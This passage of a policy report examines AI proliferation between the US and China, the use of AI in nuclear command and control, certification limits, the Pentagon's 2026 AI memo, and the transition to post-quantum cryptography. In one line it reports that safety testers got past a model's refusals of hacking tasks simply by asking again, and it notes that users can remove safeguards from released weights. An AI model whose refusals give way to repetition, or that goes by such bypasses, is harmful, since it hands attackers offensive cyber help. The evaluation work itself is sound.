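The basic ideas behind today's models are public. Google researchers published the transformer, the design most language models use, in 2017, and Chinese companies have published detailed accounts of their own methods. Competitors still have to work out what others keep secret, but they know a result is possible and roughly how someone reached it.

Falling prices widen access further. The cost of performance comparable to GPT-4 fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens (the small units of text that models process) in three years, according to Mozilla research reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Prices also vary widely between current models. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which journalists had seven models build the same online coffee shop. Most of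 the sites worked fully, but the job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with an Alibaba model.

Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. This requires only access to the better model, so a company that sells a closed model also gives competitors answers to train on. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation. Kimi K3's weaker results in hacking are consistent with the accusation, since a distilled model may do well on common tasks and worse on harder ones, but they could equally reflect less computing power or different priorities.

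Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, transfers its capabilities most completely. The developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can often remove its safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Stealing a model's weights would have much the same effect, and a file the size of Kimi K3 would fit on one ordinary hard drive. Resold access, in which a middleman opens accounts and sells their use to people the developer would refuse, transfers less because the developer can still close the accounts if it notices.

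### What slows the spread

Computing hardware is the tightest constraint on China. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compares Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chip, which performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, with Nvidia's Rubin R200, which performs up to 50 quadrillion. Chinese companies used to get round American export controls by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. In autumn 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals, and the Chinese developer Zhipu reportedly delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. American companies have also improved their defences against distillation. These measures could widen the lag to about nine months. Raschka's figures don't show this yet, but the lag would grow gradually, so the change would take time to appear in them.

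Electricity constrains China less, because it generates about twice as much as the United States. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian accepts that cheap power helps China run less efficient chips, but argues that this cannot make up for the shortage of advanced chips and memory, and that nearly two-thirds of Chinese electricity goes to industry anyway. China's leading companies also have fewer specialists. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

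Companies can also keep their best models private, as Anthropic did with the models in which METR found the clearest acceleration. Companies that do release weights are waiting longer to publish them after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons rather than safety reviews, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk described in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). Meta has moved from open to closed models, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest open model. The lag has been short in recent years partly because Chinese companies publish weights as a business strategy, which they could abandon.

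The size of the lead matters politically because Anthropic's chief executive has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

### Why computing power is a poor equivalent of plutonium

Only nine states hold nuclear weapons eight decades after the first test. The main obstacle is material. In practice, only uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are suitable for the core of a weapon, and making either in quantity requires large, specialised plants that inspectors and satellites can watch. The IAEA also defines a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone could make a first weapon, as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Secrecy doesn't explain why so few states have these weapons. Ankit Panda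 of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), points out that the scientists who built the first bomb already understood that no single secret could stop others from building one.

Some proposals for controlling AI would treat computing power like this material and limit how much anyone may use. Panda thinks the comparison has serious limits. Nobody can say in advance how much computing makes a model dangerous, because data, training methods and design also matter. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023, and that DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took about a fifth as many. DeepSeek-V3.2 still scored at least 20 points higher on the capabilities index. Better engineering can save some of the plutonium in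 a bomb, but there is no comparable prospect of making a far more powerful bomb with a fifth of the material.

States have always monopolised the nuclear material in weapons programmes, while private firms design, make and rent out most AI chips. The same chips can train a model one month and run an online shop the next. Once a model is trained, it can be copied without using up any material, whereas each new warhead needs more nuclear material.

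The comparison does hold in one respect, because the most advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make. The effects of American export controls suggest that restricting these chips can delay a rival by months. But non-proliferation has achieved much more than that, and the delay applies mainly to building frontier models. Once someone publishes a model's weights, a user needs far fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to train it.

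Panda adds that a powerful new AI system could be harder to notice than a new bomb. American aircraft detected radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but analysts disagreed about what the samples showed and President Truman remained doubtful. An AI breakthrough inside a company might leave no comparable trace.

### Ding's argument that adoption is slow

Panda suggests that AI's effects may spread as those of electricity did, without a single moment like Hiroshima when everyone can see that something has changed. Panda cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that general-purpose technologies change the balance of power through gradual adoption across a whole economy. The country that benefits most is the one that trains enough engineers and connects research to ordinary firms, even if another country made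 the first breakthroughs. Adoption takes decades because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor, and gained more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

Some recent evidence supports Ding. Mozilla found that 73 per cent of large enterprises had adopted closed AI models but only 57 per cent had adopted open ones, even though open models cost less. Business Standard attributes the difference to the work of deploying, managing and governing open models. These percentages count any adoption, so they probably overstate how many firms have reorganised around AI. Nuclear institutions face greater obstacles. At a meeting of more than 60 specialists in February 2026, participants told the Federation of American Scientists that officials often don't understand current models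 well enough to write precise rules, while AI developers know too little about nuclear operations to predict how their systems would behave there. Participants also said that AI models can be very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, which makes them hard to certify for general use.

The spread of AI appears much faster when companies that already use it change supplier. @IT reports that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in July 2026. According to El Financiero, the American start-up Polsia cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax. Switching is easy once the surrounding software exists, and OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to do it. Ding's argument concerns the earlier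 and harder step of building an organisation that can use the technology well.

War can speed up military adoption of AI. In Ukraine, both sides have fielded drones with software that keeps them on target in the last seconds of flight if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The task is narrow, the drones are cheap and expendable, and soldiers find out within days whether a change works. None of this is true of nuclear command, where a failed trial could be catastrophic and real use gives no feedback.

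Press reports said that US forces used Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose AI model, to help assess intelligence and identify targets in operations against Iran in 2026. At the time, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute over limits on military use. If the reports are right, a large military can use a commercial model in operations while still disputing the terms of use with its supplier. The reports concern conventional strikes and give little detail about what the model contributed, so they are not evidence that AI is used in nuclear decisions. The Pentagon wants to speed up adoption further by deploying new models within 30 days of their release.

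Ding's argument holds up better for large organisations than for small ones. A navy may be able to download a new model within months, but it cannot reorganise its submarine hunting that quickly. A small group of hackers has no procurement office and little to reorganise, so it can start using a model almost as soon as it gets access. A nuclear planner might therefore reasonably expect rivals' overall military strength to change slowly and still prepare for a rapid increase in attacks on computer networks.

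### What is known about the nuclear-armed states

The public evidence is best for the United States, thinner for China and thinner still for India. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a survey for SIPRI, draws on official documents and on technical, media and industry reports. Many of its examples concern aircraft, missiles and satellites that can support nuclear forces but also have other uses, so an AI system on a nuclear-capable bomber isn't necessarily involved in any nuclear task.

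American documents and industry reports describe AI being used to maintain and plan for the B-52H bomber, diagnose problems in parts of NC3, and manage the nuclear stockpile. The national laboratories that design and maintain American warheads use OpenAI's models. For some of these uses, Saalman says only that AI "may have been" integrated. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting were more definite that AI is already in some components of NC3. Since 2022, official policy has required a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Without a new Nuclear Posture Review, it is harder to tell whether that policy will last.

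China has published little about how its nuclear command works. Technical and media sources describe AI in the guidance of the DF-26 missile, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, and in radars, early-warning systems and bombers. A November 2025 government white paper mentions building up strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response, and Saalman infers that AI would help Chinese forces sort warning data faster. The inference is plausible, but it does not show that China has a working system. In 2024 China and the United States jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 China returned to a broader phrase about human control of "relevant weapon systems", and it has not defined what control means.

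India's official statements on military AI mostly concern border surveillance, drones and conventional warfare, and its officials are reluctant to discuss nuclear applications. Saalman finds signs of AI in the manufacture of missiles that can carry nuclear weapons, such as the Agni, and in a management system for future warships, including nuclear vessels. The evidence is therefore stronger for factories and ship maintenance than for targeting or command.

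The other six states fall outside Saalman's survey, and an earlier SIPRI country-by-country study dates from June 2020, before the current generation of models. What is widely known about them concerns promises, older automation or conventional weapons:

- Russia inherited Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system designed to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership. It is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Neither establishes that Russia uses modern machine learning in nuclear command.
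- Britain and France joined the United States in 2022 in promising to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear use. Such a promise leaves room for AI in warning, planning and maintenance.
- Israel has used AI to suggest targets in Gaza, but it has no public policy on AI in controlling its unacknowledged nuclear arsenal.
- Pakistan has called for binding international limits on autonomous weapons, which reveals little about its own nuclear forces.
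- North Korean state media have shown Kim Jong Un watching tests of drones that they said used AI. The claims are hard to check and do not concern nuclear command.

Public information may be a poor guide to which countries are furthest ahead in using AI in their nuclear forces. The United States may appear to lead partly because it publishes the most. A state that says nothing could be avoiding AI in its nuclear forces or already using it, and its rivals may plan for the worse possibility.

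### Institutions with more parties than they were built for

The NPT defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. It could draw this clear line because a nuclear test is a distinct event. AI has no comparable event, and far more states already have useful models than the nine that have nuclear weapons. An agreement with many members can also lack the most important states. Saalman reports that 58 signatories backed a declaration on responsible military AI in 2023 and that 63 countries endorsed its successor in 2024, but China and India joined neither.

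Private companies now also belong in these discussions. The Federation of American Scientists contrasts AI with the Manhattan Project, in which the American government directed the work and controlled who had access. Today the government is a customer for most frontier models, and it may depend on a supplier that changes a model, restricts its use or disagrees about its purpose. Downloading a model avoids that dependence because the developer cannot then alter or withdraw it, but the government has to test and secure it. The Federation suggests regular exchanges between AI companies, military operators and nuclear laboratories, including a way to report incidents. Its participants doubted that governments could simply copy the non-proliferation system for AI, and preferred to start with small agreements on definitions, testing and uses to rule out.

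Finally, people outside nuclear-armed governments can now interfere more easily. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow could usually assume that a serious intrusion into their military networks came from the other side or its allies. A criminal group with a downloaded AI model could now break into a weakly defended supplier of nuclear equipment, or release a convincing fake during a crisis. Two governments can use a hotline to explain what their own forces did, but neither may know who was responsible for an incident like this, and their promises of restraint do not bind outsiders.

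## Planning nuclear forces and approving AI for command systems

To prepare for rivals with better AI, or for hackers with a downloaded model, a government has to change its own plans and equipment. The United States publishes the most about how it does this. Its officials assess the threat, review policy, write requirements, buy a system, test and certify it, put it into service and check it periodically. These steps overlap, and the slowest take decades.

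### From threat assessment to working equipment

Threat assessments are the quickest part of planning nuclear forces. The Pentagon reports on China's military every year, and its assessment can change considerably between editions. In *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, the US Air Force general responsible for nuclear deterrence testifies that China has more than 600 warheads and is on course for more than 1,000 by 2030 (Gebara, 2026). Gebara also concedes that the world has become more complex since the United States began its current nuclear programmes, and that they may not be enough.

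Policy reviews are less regular. The Pentagon is conducting a narrower "nuclear strategy review" in place of a full Nuclear Posture Review. It covers how to deter Russia and China at once, the pace of modernisation and whether the planned forces are sufficient (Liang, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, 2026). The official responsible for the review did not include AI when listing its topics for Congress in March. The review was still under way in August (Arms Control Association, *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 2026).

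Developing and buying weapons takes much longer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that major weapon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. In its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), GAO expects this average to rise, because some programmes have postponed intermediate milestones without moving their delivery dates. The Pentagon also has a faster route, meant to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. Congress has set a similar target for warheads. A new programme aims to produce the first unit of a new or modified weapon within five years of starting work, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*.

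| Step | American example | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | Report on China's military power | Every year | Gebara |
| Policy review | Last three posture reviews | 4 to 8 years apart | Congressional Research Service |
| Requirements | Sentinel missile, from start of development (September 2020) to a planned requirements review (May 2026) | Over 5 years | GAO |
| Development and purchase | Average for major programmes | Over 12 years | GAO |
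| Software certification | New nuclear cruise missile, from last planned software delivery to expected end of certification problems | About 8 months | GAO |
| Entry into service | Secure communications satellites, from first launch (2010) to full changeover (2025) | 15 years | Congressional Research Service; Gebara |
| Periodic check | Assessment of how well NC3 would withstand cyberattack | Every year | Congressional Research Service |

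Sentinel, the planned replacement for America's land-based missiles, is unusually troubled. Its costs rose so much that the Pentagon had to reassess the whole programme in 2024, and engineers have written only about 18 per cent of its software. The satellites, which replaced a 1980s generation, are more typical of command systems.

Other parts of the NC3 renewal are at different stages. The Air Force awarded the contract for a new flying command post in April 2024, and the contractor began several years of testing in August 2025. The Navy's E-6B aircraft can send launch orders to land-based missiles if the control centres on the ground are destroyed. The Pentagon gave the Air Force the job of replacing it in this role only in November 2025, and planners are still working out what the new aircraft must do. The Congressional Budget Office expects NC3 to cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034.

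Britain and France publish enough to show similar timescales. Britain's Parliament approved new missile submarines in 2016, and the first should enter service in the early 2030s. France launched its submarine programme in 2021 and expects the first submarine around 2035, with the class serving until about 2090. Russia said in February 2024 that it had modernised 95 per cent of its nuclear forces, a claim that is hard to check. Outsiders can photograph China's new missile silos but know little about when China decided to build them.

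### How long an assumption about AI lasts

Threat assessors can revise their views of AI every year, but requirements are harder to change because contractors design and price equipment around them. Development of the Sentinel missile began in September 2020, two and a half years before the release of GPT-4, and the Air Force hopes to field the first missiles in the early 2030s. If the original plans assumed that an attacker would need months to find a flaw in the ground software, that assumption will be more than ten years old when the missile enters service.

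Once a requirement is built into a nuclear system, it could stand for decades. The missile that Sentinel replaces entered service in 1970. The Air Force's current nuclear cruise missile entered service in 1982 with a design life of ten years and is now in its 44th year. The aircraft replacing the E-6B may matter most because its requirements are still open. If it enters service when the E-6B retires in 2038 and lasts as long, it will fly until the 2080s.

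Most of a missile's design doesn't depend on AI, since better software won't make a silo easier to crush. But AI could undermine assumptions about how quickly an opponent can find flaws in code, locate hidden forces or forge a message. Engineers can limit the damage by making the affected parts replaceable. The Sentinel missile program had no plan for a modular design in 2020 and has one now. However, replacement parts for a nuclear weapon still need certification, and Sentinel already has more code to certify than its managers expected.

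Policy assumptions can age in the same way. The American commitment to keep a human in the loop comes from the posture review of October 2022, which the Pentagon published about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the current administration prefers the 2018 review and that its policy chief considers it sufficient. The 2018 review did not mention AI directly, as Mishra and Reiner (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. Congress has partly filled the gap with a policy statement in a defence law for 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's order requires positive human action. The 2022 commitment was wider because it also covered the actions that inform the president's decision.

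### The 30-day rule

The Pentagon set a very different pace for AI in a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War (2026), wants the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release and will make this a primary criterion when it buys models. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not in a statute. The memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate where these checks hold up experiments and deployment. The department also asks officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

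The memo neither mentions nuclear systems nor exempts them. It calls for AI in every part of the department, and it went to the commanders of all the combatant commands, including Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. One of its seven leading projects aims to move deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure", but the memo does not specify whether this includes nuclear deterrence. A classified annex may clarify this.

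The 30-day rule probably has little direct effect on nuclear command, because it applies to general-purpose models with a public release date, not to the software that recognises a missile launch. The board's power to waive requirements could matter more. The board can't set aside the annual cyber assessment or the 2025 policy statement, because both are in law. But the human-in-the-loop commitment is only executive policy, and Hays traces the Pentagon's rules for keeping nuclear weapons safe and under control to a departmental instruction, which is not a statute either. On the wording alone, the board might be able to waive parts of those rules. Nothing in the memo suggests that anyone intends this, but the memo also lacks an exemption for nuclear systems, which would have ruled it out.

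### Why AI is difficult to certify

The report from the Federation of American Scientists' February roundtable contains the strongest statement that testing has fallen behind. It calls the most immediate gap institutional, because testing, shared norms and understanding between AI developers and nuclear officials all lag behind the uses people are finding for AI. Participants doubted that ordinary software procurement and evaluation would be good enough. This is expert opinion, not measurement, and the Future of Life Institute, which funded the event and was a partner in it, campaigns for stricter limits on AI. But the technical reasons for the gap are easy to follow.

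Older warning software follows fixed rules that engineers can read and check, and the same input always produces the same output. Mishra and Reiner report that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. A large language model usually has none of these properties. It can give different answers to the same question, and its abilities are uneven, so success on one task is weak evidence that it will succeed at a similar one.

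Testers therefore have to rely on statistics. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough perfect trials to push that chance down to 0.05, which works out at roughly

n ≈ 3/p

Showing that a model fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about three million. Even that many trials would not be enough for nuclear command. These figures apply only if the trials resemble real use, and nobody has data from a nuclear war. The inputs must also arrive by chance, whereas an opponent would look for the ones that make the model fail.

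An update makes most of this work obsolete. The new version may behave differently in ways its developer didn't intend, so the count has to start again. A computer could easily run 3,000 automated trials a month, but the Federation's participants wanted evaluators to test the people and the model together, because a model that does well alone can still mislead an officer who trusts it too much or misreads its display. If each trial took an officer 20 minutes, 3,000 trials would take 1,000 hours, and under the 30-day rule the next version might arrive before the trials were finished.

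The Federation suggests a separate testing system for nuclear uses of AI that would cover false alarms, deliberate manipulation and the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. Many of the AI models would run on isolated, classified networks, so the government would need a secure way to bring in outside engineers. In his essay for the Federation, Ankit Panda adds that the American programme for vetting people with nuclear duties will have to expand, because some people's behaviour has changed after prolonged contact with AI systems.

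A simpler solution is to certify one version of a model and never update it. The test results then stay valid, but the model becomes outdated, which the January memo forbids. An old model may be adequate for predicting when a pump will fail, but it may not be adequate for defending a network against attackers who use the latest models. In network defense, the Pentagon therefore has to choose between a tested model and a current one.

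### Fail-safe reviews

Certification covers one system at a time, whereas a fail-safe review independently examines all of a country's nuclear weapons and the systems around them, to make accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use as unlikely as possible. The US Congress ordered one in the defence law for 2022, with particular attention to cyber risks, and that year's Nuclear Posture Review endorsed it. The previous comparable American review took place in the early 1990s.

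Isabelle Williams's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in September 2026, called for a new generation of fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state. Williams argues that earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions and that engineers can adequately test the technology. AI may undermine all three assumptions. She also thinks the debate about keeping a human in the loop is too narrow, because AI is already moving into intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations, where it can affect how leaders see a threat long before anyone considers a launch.

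The proposal is more practical than a treaty because each government can carry out its own review in secret without trusting anyone else. The review would have to start by finding out where AI is already in use, including in offices whose staff do not consider their work part of the nuclear enterprise. The proposal's weakness is timing, because if 30 years pass between reviews, or even five, most of the models examined will be gone before the next one. A review would stay useful for longer if it also set conditions that trigger a fresh check, such as a change of model or supplier.

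### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The military's AI suppliers can change suddenly, as happened in early 2026. The January memo required officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days, which would stop companies from restricting legal military work. Anthropic, whose Claude models were already running on classified networks, insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon gave it until 27 February to drop them. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The Pentagon also declared the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court.

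Neither exception was specifically about nuclear command, but the episode is a useful test of how easily the government can replace a model. The memo allows 30 days to bring in a new model, while the president's order allowed six months to remove one. Replacing a model inside a certified nuclear system would probably take longer, because the replacement would need its own tests. The Pentagon could lose access to a model if the company enforced its terms or the government banned the company. A contractual right to keep using a tested copy would reduce this risk, but the Pentagon might then have to fix problems without the developer's help. The Federation of American Scientists considers the dispute a lesson for everyone who works on AI and nuclear weapons.

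### The case that caution works

Many of these worries would matter less if the organisations that run nuclear forces kept immature AI out, and there is good evidence that they do. Scharre and Depp (2026) report that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continues, for example on the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department is concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

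AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) explains why this might last. Conventional war now involves finding and hitting large numbers of moving targets, and American forces struck more than 10,000 in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. Nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose in advance, so AI's speed is much less useful for them. Leaders also don't want to give up the most important decision they could ever make. Authoritarian leaders may be the least willing, and in China one man has the authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Any AI used in those decisions would have to withstand an enemy feeding it false data, and researchers have found that problem very hard to solve.

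The history of American nuclear command supports this argument. Mishra and Reiner found that the AI in NC3 so far consists of narrow tools for jobs such as detection, maintenance and training. For at least two years, the new cruise missile's managers have treated software certification as a schedule risk, and GAO warns that extra work to satisfy the certifiers could cause delays. An organisation that accepts such delays for conventional code is unlikely to rush a chatbot into its launch system. Slowness has also had an accidental benefit, because older analogue equipment is less exposed to some kinds of cyberattack, as Hays notes.

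This is a convincing argument against the fear that a government will soon let AI launch nuclear weapons, but it is less reassuring about other risks. The Chinese requests were public, and a military is unlikely to advertise its most secret projects. A low priority can change with a new secretary or crisis, and the January memo treats certification as an obstacle. AI Frontiers itself argues that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, misjudgement and weapons that leave less time to decide.

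### Tools that influence decisions without certification

Certification covers equipment, such as radars, radios and the software that sends orders, but not all the information that passes through it. Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a general-purpose model to summarise hundreds of reports about a rival's submarines, and the model overstates how many have left port. The analyst repeats the error in a briefing, which reaches the president over a certified network. An untested model has then influenced the president's decision, even though every certified component worked correctly.

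Some tools are much closer to nuclear warning than this. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a system that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors for NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. The data used to sit in separate systems, and combining it has helped operators assess threats faster. Pathfinder affects what operators see first and what they might overlook, although they still judge what it shows them and it can't launch anything.

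The Federation of American Scientists is concerned about function creep, in which a tool that starts in a harmless supporting role gradually takes on a more sensitive one. It recommends requiring a new review, new tests and fresh approval before any tool changes roles in this way. This rule is sensible, but it would miss the analyst's summary, because the model in that example keeps the same role and only its output is passed on. A rule that applies to the information would work better, such as one requiring analysts to mark any AI-generated judgement in material that goes to nuclear commanders.

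Human analysts aren't certified either, and they have made serious mistakes. But copies of one model may all make the same mistake, whereas people in separate offices tend to make different ones. The January memo's goal is to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models. Two reports could then seem to confirm each other when both rest on the same model's error. Nuclear planners could treat analysis as they already treat warning sensors, counting two assessments as independent only if they did not come from the same model.

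## Protecting nuclear communications when AI finds weaknesses faster

Certification covers only the weaknesses that testers know to look for. If someone later finds a new one in a system's software or cryptography, the operators have to repair it before an attacker uses it. AI is making the search for weaknesses much faster, but it speeds up repairs to military command networks less, because those repairs can require recertification or new hardware.

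### Finding a flaw and fixing it

Someone who finds a software flaw can report it to the maker or keep it for an attack. Once the maker knows, it writes and tests a fix, which every operator then has to install. AI can help find the flaw, write code to exploit it, write the fix and run automated tests. It can't do much to get the fix onto a submarine at sea or a chip that accepts no updates. Certification can also add months even when the code is ready, as with the new nuclear cruise missile.

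Faster searching can leave a slow operator worse off even if it helps attackers and defenders equally. Suppose defenders find a flaw after d months, attackers find it after a months, and repair takes r months. Attackers can then use the flaw for

exposure = d + r − a

months, or never if the result is negative. With d = 10, a = 12 and r = 6, the exposure lasts four months. If AI makes both searches ten times faster, defenders find the flaw after 1 month and attackers after 1.2, and the exposure grows to 5.8 months. The defenders still find it first, but their lead has shrunk from two months to about six days, and the repair takes as long as before.

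These numbers are only illustrative. In the same example, cutting the repair time to one month would reduce the exposure to 0.8 months. Giving defenders the faster search tool five months before attackers get it would have the same effect. That head start is realistic, given the lag that AISI measured for open-weight models in hacking.

Releasing a fix can also reveal the weakness, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what was wrong with it. AI speeds up this comparison too, so the last operators to install a fix run the greatest risk. This applies more to commercial software inside a military network than to classified software, which outsiders can't normally obtain.

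### Mythos Preview and the cost of hurried repairs

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start in April 2026. It judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release, and gave it to a limited number of selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek report on American controls over AI releases. The US government later blocked two successors to Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for several weeks on national security grounds, although a White House official denied that the government approves or rejects releases.

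Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June 2026 and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. If the capability spreads, the gain in exploitation is the more dangerous of the two, because attackers need working exploits. Defenders need to find flaws, and better exploitation helps them mainly in deciding which flaws to fix first.

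In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the encryption rules for American military and intelligence networks. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to patching, at a time when many organisations were hurrying to fix flaws that AI had found.

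That is one official's explanation of one outage, but it illustrates a difficulty for nuclear command. Under the always/never standard, a patch that takes a warning network offline is a failure, and could be a dangerous one in a crisis. Operators have good reason to test patches slowly, even though each extra week of testing adds a week to r.

### How encryption protects messages and equipment

In symmetric encryption, two people protect their messages with a single secret key, which they have to share beforehand, for example by courier. Public-key encryption avoids that step by using a pair of keys. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it.

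Public-key methods depend on calculations that are easy in one direction and extremely hard to reverse. Gongora's *AI threat calls for encryption overhaul* gives the example of multiplying two large prime numbers. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding the two primes from 3,233 is somewhat harder. RSA, a widely used method, relies on numbers hundreds of digits long, which conventional computers can't factor in any practical time using publicly known methods. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common type, relies on a different one-way calculation. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could reverse such calculations far more efficiently. Post-quantum cryptography replaces them with problems that researchers believe neither conventional nor quantum computers can solve.

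A private key can also produce a digital signature, which anyone with the public key can check. Many devices accept updates to their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls them, only with a valid signature. Someone who could forge signatures might therefore get a device to accept altered firmware. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) explains that firmware signing is urgent because engineers often can't easily update the part of a device that checks signatures, so a signing method may have to last as long as the equipment.

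Breaking a code can also expose old messages. Intelligence agencies record encrypted traffic that they can't read yet and keep it until they can, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA says that adversaries are already doing this, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows how much time this takes away from defenders. If information must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in z years, there is a problem whenever

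x + y > z

New encryption doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded. If a military sends a war plan that must stay secret for 25 years just before it replaces the link's encryption in 2031, the old encryption has to hold until 2056. Most orders to a submarine lose their value much sooner, but warhead designs and command procedures can stay useful for decades.

### From 2035 to "immediately"

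On 7 September 2022, NSA (2022) published its first post-quantum requirements for national security systems, the networks that hold classified information or are critical to military and intelligence work. Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022) reported that the agency aimed to finish switching to post-quantum algorithms by 2035.

By December 2024, a revised government policy had added earlier deadlines. The NSA told owners that new purchases would have to comply from 1 January 2027. By the end of 2030, owners would have to phase out equipment that couldn't support the new methods, and by the end of 2031 they would have to use those methods everywhere, with some exceptions. The revision also cancelled eight years of accumulated waivers, which forced several systems to modernise.

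In June 2026 President Trump ordered civilian agencies to move faster as well. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for high-value systems, depending on their use. The Department of War chose the same two years for its own forces, and its *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* includes weapon platforms. In early October the NSA repeated the 2027 rule for purchases and the 2030 phase-out, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*. The main dates for national security systems had therefore not moved in almost two years, during which AI had improved greatly.

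On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of these systems to speed up the change immediately. AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect encryption now in use, and the agency called these discoveries, along with quantum computing, a "significant threat". It asked owners to list all the encryption they depend on, prioritize firmware signatures and plan for new hardware where needed, MeriTalk reported. It also asked them to isolate and monitor anything they can't fix at once.

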